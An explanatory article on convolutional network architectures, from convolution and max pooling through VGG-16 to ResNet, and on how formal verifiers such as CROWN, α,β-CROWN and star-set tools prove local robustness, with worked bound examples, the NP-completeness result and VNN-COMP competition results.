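# Convolutional neural network architectures and the difficulty of verifying them

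## How a convolutional network works and how a verifier analyses it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. Most CNNs work on images, which they classify, search for objects or label pixel by pixel. Someone who knows the network can often change the predicted class by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to rule out such failures by proving that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many inputs to try. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and if each may go up or down one brightness step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible images.

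### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

A grey image is a grid of numbers, and a colour image is three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by a fixed set of weights (the filter), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the result to the matching place in an output grid.

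The one-dimensional case fits on a line. Take an input of five numbers x₁ to x₅ and a filter with weights a, b, c. The layer computes a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃, then a·x₂ + b·x₃ + c·x₄, then a·x₃ + b·x₄ + c·x₅. That is multiplication by the matrix

```
a b c 0 0
0 a b c 0
0 0 a b c
```

Six of the 15 entries are zero, and the other nine repeat three values. A convolution is therefore a sparse linear map with shared weights. A fully connected layer of the same size, in which every output depends on every input, could have 15 different weights. Convolutions are the easy part of the network for a verifier, because any method that can handle multiplication by a matrix can handle them, and the zeros and repeats only save time and memory.

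Real layers have many channels. Each filter spans all the input channels and produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 filters turns the three channels of a photograph into 64.

A network made only of such layers would be equivalent to a single linear map, however many layers it had. An activation function between the layers prevents this. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which each neuron applies to its weighted sum. When the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. The function is linear on each side of 0, and the difficulty for a verifier comes from the kink where the two pieces meet.

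Many CNNs also contain pooling layers, which shrink the grid. Average pooling replaces each block of, say, 2 × 2 numbers with their mean and is again linear. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each block. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), taking the largest of four numbers adds as much nonlinearity as three ReLUs. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) provides some evidence that this makes verification harder. König asked whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could alter its predicted class. At least one of three GPU-based verifiers answered 2,308 of 2,500 such questions about ReLU networks without max pooling, but only 128 of 400 about networks with it. The two groups contained different networks, so pooling may not account for the whole gap.

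Depth is the number of layers stacked in this way. Each output depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the image after one 3 × 3 convolution and on a 5 × 5 patch after two, so later layers can respond to larger shapes. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The size of a network can mean its number of parameters or its number of activations, and in a CNN the two differ greatly. Parameters are the weights and biases learned in training, and activations are the values the neurons take when an image passes through. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 filters on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 3·3·3·64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,792 parameters. If the layer pads the borders to keep the grid the same size, it produces 224·224·64 activations, about 3.2 million. (A fully connected layer between the same two arrays would need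 about 483 billion weights.) Each activation then usually goes through a ReLU, and a verifier has to reason about these ReLUs. The parameter count, the figure people normally quote, is therefore a poor guide to how hard a CNN is to verify.

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 already had layers of this general kind. From 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained CNNs to read handwritten digits, and their LeNet-5 of 1998 had about 60,000 parameters. The approach remained a niche until 2012, when AlexNet, with 60 million parameters and ReLU activations, won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. VGG-16 followed in 2014 and ResNet, with up to 152 layers, in 2015. Designers then turned to networks for phones that needed less computation, such as MobileNet (2017) and EfficientNet (2019). After 2020 vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another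 directly, achieved many of the top results, until ConvNeXt (2022), a convolutional network that adopted some of their design features, matched them. Verification started with much smaller networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of fully connected networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These were ten times larger than the largest networks that earlier methods had verified.

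### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network assigns to its correct class c, and write f_j(x) for the score of class j on input x. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. Every pixel value may move by up to ε independently of the others, so the permitted inputs form a box around x₀. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, ε = 1/255 is one brightness step. Common choices of ε for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, are 2/255 and 8/255.

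For each wrong class j, a verifier looks for the smallest value that f_c(x) − f_j(x) can take in the box. If it can guarantee that this value is above zero for all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, the property holds. Most tools frame this as a search for a counterexample, an input in the box that breaks the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

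A proof of this kind covers only one image at one radius. Researchers therefore describe a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated ε.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every question it accepts, given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its analysis is too coarse to decide. If a complete verifier reaches a time limit before it finishes, the user learns no more than from an "unknown" result.

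### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A network small enough to check by hand is sufficient to show how the main methods work. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

Suppose the property to prove is f ≤ 2.5. It holds because the maximum of f on the square is 2. There, f equals 2x₁ where both neurons are active, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ where only one is, and 0 where neither is, and none of these exceeds 2. A person can list the cases for two neurons, but this doesn't scale to large networks. Verifiers therefore usually use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the output by passing bounds through the layers.

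The cheapest version passes intervals. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b and each input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻. Then y lies between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The output is smallest when inputs with positive weights take their smallest values and inputs with negative weights take their largest. A ReLU then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the example, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2] and f lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove f ≤ 2.5. f could reach 4 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 2, but y₁ = 2 needs x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 needs x₂ = −1. The interval calculation misses this conflict because it doesn't track that the two neurons share their inputs.

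Linear bounds keep it. Instead of a number, each neuron gets a bound that is a linear function of the inputs, and the only obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. A neuron whose sum y lies in [l, u] is stable if the interval does not cross zero. With l ≥ 0 the ReLU just returns y, with u ≤ 0 it returns 0, and in both cases there is nothing to approximate. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. For it the verifier uses a relaxation, a simpler set that encloses every value the ReLU can take. The tightest one with straight sides is a triangle. Its two lower sides are ReLU(y) ≥ 0 and ReLU(y) ≥ y, and its upper side is the line through the two end points of the graph:

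ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The line is exact at y = l and y = u. Its error is largest at y = 0, where the true value is 0 and the line has height −ul/(u − l). Wider intervals make taller triangles, so loose bounds in one layer cause looser ones in the next.

Both neurons of the example have l = −2 and u = 2, which makes the upper line 2(y + 2)/4 = y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

f ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

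This time x₂ cancels, as it should. The bound has come down from 4 to 3, which is still not enough. The remaining error comes from the triangles. For example, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the relaxation allows each to output up to 1.5.

In a deep network the same substitution runs backwards from the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. To bound the output from above, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each one that has a negative coefficient with a lower line. The result is linear in the sums that enter those ReLUs, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels. The verifier maximises it by setting each pixel with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each pixel with a negative coefficient to the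 bottom. This method is called CROWN. Its lower line is λy, with any slope λ between 0 and 1, and a later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound. Tuning would not help in the example, which uses only upper lines. The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and finding them becomes the largest part of the computation in a CNN with millions of activations.

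Intervals take little more computation than running the network twice, but their bounds can be very loose. To spread the computation over two GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin fell back on intervals for some hidden neurons of digit-recognition networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds hardly moved with two layers, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four and by up to 792 with six. A bound that is off by hundreds proves nothing about class scores. Depth alone did not produce the whole effect, because the deeper networks also had more stretches that needed the fallback.

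Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound and all incomplete. For the example, each of them would answer "unknown".

### Branch and bound

When its bounds are too weak to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases using branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, computes separate bounds for the cases where the neuron is active and inactive, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too weak. It stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

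Splitting the example on its first neuron gives two cases, inactive and active. If the neuron is inactive, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the first ReLU contributes 0. The second contributes at most 2, so f ≤ 2, which is enough to verify this case.

If the first neuron is active, its ReLU returns x₁ + x₂ with no approximation. The second neuron is still unstable and still needs its line, and the bound becomes

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1,

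which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Nothing has improved here, so the verifier splits this case on the second neuron. With that neuron active as well, f = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With it inactive, f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Both are below 2.5 and the proof is complete, after three closed cases rather than the four that a full enumeration would have needed.

Once every neuron has a fixed state, no approximation is left, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. Some tools split the input box instead of the neurons, which works well for networks with a handful of inputs, as in aircraft control, but badly for image networks with thousands of inputs. The current dominant tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a GPU. Its refinements matter most for deep residual networks.

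### Why the number of cases can explode

Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so k of them have 2^k combinations. Within one combination the network is linear, so a fast linear programming algorithm can determine whether the property holds. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which could reach 2^300, about 2 × 10^90, for the 300 neurons of the collision-avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues reported that general-purpose solvers, which take the cases one after another, run into this growth in practice and can handle only very small networks. Their own method delayed splitting ReLUs into cases, and many never needed to be split.

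So 2^k is an upper limit on the number of cases. As with the first neuron above, good bounds close a case early, and this removes all the cases below it. How near a verifier comes to the limit depends on how many neurons are unstable and how tight the bounds are. The tool ReluSplitter shows the effect of instability by rewriting a network into another that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. Its developers at George Mason University use the rewritten networks as harder test problems.

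Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that there is a fast algorithm that avoids case splitting. A problem is in the class NP if a short certificate lets a computer check a "yes" answer quickly. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses can be made true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause has three terms, such as "A or B or not C". Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a ReLU network, so that a verifier that could decide the network's property would also solve the 3-SAT problem.

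The construction uses small building blocks. Let the inputs be 0 for false and 1 for true. Negation is 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and y = 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y = 1. The network outputs the sum of the clause values. A formula with n clauses has a solution exactly when some input makes the output equal to n.

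Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, work through a formula with three clauses: (X₀ or X₁ or X₁), (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂), (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃). Setting X₁ and X₂ to 1 satisfies all three, and the network outputs 3. Setting X₁ to 1 and the other variables to 0 makes the last clause false, and the network outputs 2. If a verifier proved that the output never reaches 3 for some other three-clause formula, it would also prove that the formula has no solution.

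A verifier's inputs range over whole intervals, so the proof must still force them to be 0 or 1. The original proof, by Katz and colleagues, has a flaw at this step. For each input x, they add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to allow only values close to 0 or 1, but it also allows x = 1/2, where both terms are 0. Sälzer and Lange replace the expression with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

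They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that it could always be written in polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Given that list, a linear program can check whether a matching counterexample exists. Their journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the argument to every piecewise linear activation function and derives the missing limit on the digits. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues concluded in 2017. This is true even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however large the linear part grows, which again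 shows that the difficulty comes from the activation functions rather than the convolutions.

This worst-case result rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. It doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people train in practice, which has to be found by running the tools on them.

### How the annual competition measures verifiers

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the current results, from July 2026. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 images for one pair of classifiers. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on them. Benchmarks supported by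 at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. The rules cap their total at six hours per benchmark, though two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, so proposers must choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. The residual networks for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet datasets get 100 seconds per image, while VGG-16, with 18 instances, gets an average of 20 minutes per instance. A property counts as unsolved if a tool can't prove it within the time limit, even if the tool could prove it overnight.

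The organisers run all tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one of two with a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on a machine with 32 cores and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory, which is modest compared with the hardware used to train large networks. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. Tools get no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

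The penalty is heavy because a tool can give wrong answers even when its method is sound in theory. In the regular track of 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Most properties have no known correct answer to check against, so some benchmarks are built to provide one. SAT ReLU, for example, uses the encoding of 3-SAT to turn 100 random formulas, half of them with solutions, into networks with one hidden layer, so the correct verdict is known in advance. Because of rounding, a counterexample very near the boundary may hold in one program and fail in another. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with zero tolerance in a fixed reference program.

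α,β-CROWN won the 2026 round, as it had won in 2025, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The entry called SuperSimple is more instructive than its ninth place suggests. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a case. It proved 544 properties against the winner's 1,982. Part of that gap comes from benchmarks on which it recorded no result, but much of what verifiers can now prove evidently depends on branching.

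The 94% should be interpreted cautiously because nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons and 30 inputs, which are far smaller than any image network. The total also does not measure progress over time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same tool settled 2,575 instances in 2025, but on 16 regular benchmarks instead of 24. Developers also see the benchmarks beforehand and can tune their tools to them. König ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 networks and found that the leading tools often solve different instances, which is not visible in a ranking by total score.

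Comparing scores across benchmarks is even riskier, because several benchmarks deliberately leave out easy instances, so a low score reflects only the instances that remain. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, but keep some with known counterexamples (about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances). The selection for the vision transformers excludes both the images that were easy to verify and every image for which an attack found a counterexample.

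A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University assembled from six small CNNs shows the size of the distortion. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. He then sampled by running time, taking ten images per network, three of which had timed out. In those runs, the verifier had settled 95% of all the questions but only 70% of those chosen for the benchmark, a difference due entirely to how the images were selected.

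## VGG-16: a plain deep network with 138 million parameters

VGG-16 is a plain chain of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling that ends in three fully connected layers. It has no branches or unusual operations, which makes it easy to see how size and depth alone affect a verifier. Simonyan and Zisserman designed it at the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group for the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The 16 in the name is the number of layers that have weights.

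### Thirteen small convolutions and three large layers

The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Every convolution uses 3 × 3 filters, moves them one pixel at a time and pads the borders, which preserves the width and height. Five max-pooling layers each halve both dimensions. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles after each of the first three poolings, up to 512. After the last pooling, 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers remain, and the fully connected layers turn these into 1,000 class scores. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a verifier can leave it out.

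The layer sizes give both counts of the network's size:

| Part of the network | Grid | Layers | Parameters | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 224 × 224 | 2 convolutions, 64 channels | 38,720 | 6,422,528 |
| Block 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 convolutions, 128 channels | 221,440 | 3,211,264 |
| Block 3 | 56 × 56 | 3 convolutions, 256 channels | 1,475,328 | 2,408,448 |
| Block 4 | 28 × 28 | 3 convolutions, 512 channels | 5,899,776 | 1,204,224 |
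| Block 5 | 14 × 14 | 3 convolutions, 512 channels | 7,079,424 | 301,056 |
| Fully connected | none | 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons | 123,642,856 | 8,192 |
| Total | | | 138,357,544 | 13,555,712 |

Earlier networks applied larger filters to the image. AlexNet's first layer used 11 × 11 filters and moved them four pixels at a time. Simonyan and Zisserman replaced large filters with stacks of small ones. Each output of three stacked 3 × 3 layers depends on a 7 × 7 patch of the input, as it does with a single 7 × 7 layer. If every layer has C input and C output channels, the stack has 3·9·C² = 27C² weights and the single layer has 49C², which is 81% more. The stack also applies a ReLU three times instead of once, which lets it separate the classes along more complicated boundaries.

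To test this, Simonyan and Zisserman took a 13-layer network with ten 3 × 3 convolutions and replaced each pair with one 5 × 5 convolution. The shallower network covered the same patches, but its error rate was 7% higher. They also tried a 16-layer network in which three of the convolutions had 1 × 1 filters, each adding a ReLU without widening the patch. It did better than the 13-layer network and worse than VGG-16, so the extra ReLUs and the wider patches both helped. Error fell as depth increased from 11 layers to 19, where it levelled off.

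The VGG entry came second in the classification part of the 2014 contest. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) reports a top-5 error of 7.32% for VGG, compared with 16.42% for AlexNet. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest scores.

Stacking small filters makes VGG-16 harder to verify because it adds ReLUs. A stack of three 3 × 3 layers has 45% fewer weights than a single 7 × 7 layer but three times as many ReLUs. VGG-16 also moves its filters one pixel at a time, which adds more ReLUs. It keeps the full grid of positions for its first two layers, whereas moving the filters four pixels at a time would leave a sixteenth as many positions after the first layer.

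### Where the parameters are and where the ReLUs are

The fully connected layers hold 89% of VGG-16's parameters and 0.06% of its ReLUs. The first fully connected layer has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, about 103 million, or three quarters of the network's parameters. The first two convolutional layers hold 0.03% of the parameters and 47% of the ReLUs.

AlexNet was already lopsided in this way, with 92% of its parameters but only 5% of its arithmetic in the fully connected layers, according to the textbook chapter *Blocks, Bottlenecks, and Branches*. In VGG-16, these layers account for even less of the arithmetic, about 0.8%. They use each weight once per image, which makes about 124 million multiplications out of the 15.5 billion operations listed in *Model Zoo*, an online table of trained networks. Convolutional layers do more arithmetic per weight because they reuse each weight at every position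 of the grid.

Cutting VGG-16's two hidden fully connected layers from 4,096 neurons to 512 each would shrink the network from 138 million parameters to about 28 million, but it would remove only 7,168 of the 13.6 million ReLUs. The bounds might change because the weights would differ, but a verifier would still have almost the same number of neurons to bound.

### How interval error grows with depth

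Depth makes verification harder in a way that the number of neurons does not measure. Interval bounds become looser with every layer, even when every ReLU is stable, because they discard the correlations between neurons. These correlations are strong in a CNN because two neighbouring 3 × 3 windows share six of their nine positions, and all the filters at one position have the same inputs.

The growth has a simple formula. Let r be the list of half-widths of the input intervals, so that r = ε for every pixel value in a robustness question. A layer with weight matrix W turns the half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If all ReLUs are active, they change nothing, and after n layers the interval method arrives at

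|Wₙ| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · r,

while the true half-widths are

|Wₙ · … · W₂ · W₁| · r.

The second expression multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The first removes the signs at each layer, which prevents this cancellation.

Take two neurons per layer, with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and add a bias large enough to keep both active. Two such layers give (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, plus constants. The true half-width therefore doubles every two layers. The interval half-width doubles at every layer, since each sum adds two intervals of equal width. Starting from a half-width of 1:

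| Layers | True half-width | Interval half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

With 16 layers the interval is 256 times too wide, although the network is linear throughout and has no unstable neuron.

Real layers add up hundreds or thousands of inputs instead of two, so the width grows much faster. Random weights of variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, give a rough estimate for VGG-16. ReLU networks often start training with such weights because they keep signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. The absolute values of one neuron's weights add up to about 2√(n/π), and the ReLUs halve the average width because they set about half of the neurons to 0. Each layer therefore multiplies the width by about √(n/π), which is 14 for a layer with 64 input channels (n = 576) and 38 for one with 512 (n = 4,608).

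Ignoring pooling, the factors for the 13 convolutions multiply to about 3 × 10¹⁷. With the same random weights and a very small ε, the largest true change is only a few hundred times ε. Training changes the weights, so the figure is only an indication, but no plausible correction would make plain intervals useful on an ordinarily trained VGG-16.

Linear bounds avoid this growth because they multiply the matrices before discarding signs. The bounds are exact at any depth for the two-neuron example. They lose precision only at unstable ReLUs and some pooling windows, but they need far more memory.

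### Max pooling

VGG-16 has 1.53 million pooling windows of four numbers each. Rewriting every window with three ReLUs adds 4.6 million ReLUs to the network's existing 13.6 million. A verifier can offset this increase by pooling before applying the ReLU, which leaves one ReLU per window instead of four. This gives the same result because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the largest of four ReLU outputs equals the ReLU of the largest of the four sums.

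A max-pooling window often needs no approximation. Suppose its four inputs lie in [0.9, 1.1], [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.4] and [0, 0]. The first is the largest for every permitted image because its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of the others. Pooling then copies the first input, which is a linear operation, and looseness in the other three bounds has no effect on the result. More generally, an input can be ignored if its upper bound is below another input's lower bound, so a verifier may have to compare only two of the four. Smaller perturbations give narrower intervals, so more windows have one input that is certain to be the largest.

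When two or more inputs to a pooling window could be the maximum, the verifier needs a relaxation. Any one of the inputs is a valid lower bound on the maximum. The simplest upper bound is a constant, the highest of the inputs' upper bounds. For example, if a is in [0, 2] and b is in [1, 3], the constant bound is max(a, b) ≤ 3. This bound is correct but doesn't depend on a or b, so back-substitution towards the pixels stops there and the verifier loses all correlations through this window. Every path from a pixel to a class score in VGG-16 crosses five pooling layers.

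A sloped bound keeps the connection. The maximum is a convex function, which means that a linear function lies above it on the whole box if it does so at the corners. Here the corners (a, b) = (0, 1), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 3) have maxima 1, 2, 3 and 3. The function 1.5 + b/2 takes the values 2, 2, 3 and 3 there, so

max(a, b) ≤ 1.5 + b/2.

The sloped bound is never worse than the constant 3, and it is better wherever b is below 3. In the middle of the box, at a = 1 and b = 2, the true maximum is 2 and the sloped bound gives 2.5, so its error is half that of the constant.

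Translating the maximum into ReLUs gives a looser bound in places. Writing it as b + ReLU(a − b) and using the upper line of the ReLU triangle, with a − b in [−3, 1], gives a/4 + 3b/4 + 0.75. This bound is also 2.5 in the middle of the box, but at the corner (2, 3) it is 3.5, while the constant bound gives the exact value, 3. A verifier that treats pooling as a separate operation can therefore get tighter bounds than one that translates it into ReLUs. To do so for a window of four inputs, it has to check 16 corners.

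### Changing only a few pixels

The standard robustness question lets all 150,528 input values of VGG-16 vary at once. An easier question lets only a few vary and fixes the rest. The network is the same, but the input set has far fewer dimensions, which some verifiers can exploit directly.

One way to do so is the star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points

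x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q.

The point c is the anchor, the vectors v₁ to vₘ are the generators, and the matrix P and the list q impose linear constraints on the coefficients α. An ImageStar is a star set whose anchor and generators are images. For example, suppose two pixel values may each change by up to ε. The anchor is then the original photograph, and each of the two values has a generator, an image that is 1 at that value's position and 0 elsewhere. The constraints are −ε ≤ α₁ ≤ ε and −ε ≤ α₂ ≤ ε.

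For a convolution or any other linear layer, the tool applies the layer to the anchor, applies it without the bias to each generator, and leaves the constraints unchanged. The result is exact, and with m generators this takes about as much computation as running the layer on m + 1 images. The range of a neuron is its anchor value plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. This is the second of the two half-width formulas, which takes absolute values only at the end.

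When a ReLU is unstable, the exact method splits the star in two, one part for each state of the neuron, and adds the matching constraint to each part. The approximate method keeps one star and adds a new generator for the neuron, with constraints that keep the generator's coefficient within the ReLU triangle. The exact method can need exponentially many stars, as Tumlin and colleagues note, while the approximate method has to solve increasingly large linear programs to find the range of each neuron.

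Changing only a few pixels makes verification easier for two reasons. The first is that most neurons keep the values they have for the original photograph, so the verifier can treat them as constants. A single pixel affects a 3 × 3 patch after the first convolution and a 5 × 5 patch after the second, or 2,176 of the 6.4 million ReLUs in the first block. The patch widens from layer to layer until it covers most of the 14 × 14 grid in the last block. Across all layers, one pixel can influence at most about 420,000 ReLUs, or 3% of the total.

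The second reason is geometric. If one value varies, the inputs form a line segment, and each unstable neuron that depends linearly on the input cuts this segment at no more than one point. A hundred such neurons cut it into at most 101 pieces, so nearly all of their 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states never occur. The limit is 5,051 pieces when two values vary and 166,751 when three do, as when all three colour values of one pixel can change. Deeper layers cut the pieces further, so the total can still grow large, but it starts from a small number.

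When all 150,528 input values are free, both advantages disappear. The star starts with 150,528 generators, and after the first convolution each consists of 3.2 million numbers. Storing them all would take about 1.9 terabytes. Most of the numbers are zero, since each generator affects at most 576 neurons, so a tool can save memory by storing only the nonzero ones. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, improved its handling of such sparse layers for the 2026 competition.

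### What verifiers have proved about VGG-16

Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed VGG-16 as a competition benchmark in order to push verifiers towards larger networks. The 18 properties all concern the same trained network. They range from a change to a single pixel to a change to all 150,528 input values, with randomly chosen images and pixels. In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues recorded these results:

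| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 17 | 1 | 18 of 18 |
| nnenum | 14 | 1 | 15 of 18 |
| PyRAT | 13 | 1 | 14 of 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 1 | 1 of 18 |

No tool gave a wrong answer. Since α,β-CROWN proved 17 properties, all the counterexamples must be for the one remaining property. So verifiers can handle a network with 138 million parameters and 13.6 million ReLUs, and they don't necessarily need a GPU, because nnenum and PyRAT ran on a 64-core machine without one.

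Two of these tools use ImageStars, with very different results. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes how nnenum passes ImageStars through the linear layers and combines them with methods that need less computation, such as linear bounds. nnenum proved 14 properties. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, also relies on star sets and first searches for counterexamples by trying sample inputs. It found the counterexample but proved no properties. A compact description of the input set is evidently not enough by itself, though we cannot tell from the scores which difference between the two programs was decisive.

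The result is weaker evidence of robustness. α,β-CROWN also proved a property that let all 150,528 values change, unless the one false property was the only one of that kind. But the benchmark's description specifies how many values may change and not by how much, which strongly affects the difficulty. For a small enough ε, nearly every ReLU is stable and the same entry stays the largest in nearly every pooling window, so the network is almost linear over the whole input set and a proof needs little or no branching. A full score therefore does not mean that VGG-16 is robust at the radii common for CIFAR-10. The 18 properties also do not yield a certified accuracy, because the number of values that may change differs so much between them.

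## ResNet: skip connections and much greater depth

In experiments with the VGG networks, error levelled off at 19 layers. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained networks of up to 152 layers by adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. An ensemble of these residual networks, or ResNets, won that year's ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. Because skip connections only perform addition, they introduce no new kind of operation that a verifier must approximate. But interval bounds ignore the dependence between the two values being added, and approximation errors can build up over the extra layers.

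### The residual block

Before ResNet, adding layers to a plain network eventually made it worse. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one had the higher error even on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training did not find weights that did this.

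A residual block puts that solution within easy reach. Let F(x) stand for two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them. The block outputs

ReLU(x + F(x)).

If all the weights in F are 0, the block returns x, because x comes from an earlier ReLU and is never negative. The layers only have to learn how the output should differ from x. The 34-layer network with these blocks had a top-1 error (the share of images for which the highest score belongs to the wrong class) of 25.0%, compared with 28.5% for the plain 34-layer network. The 18-layer networks had an error of 27.9% with or without skip connections.

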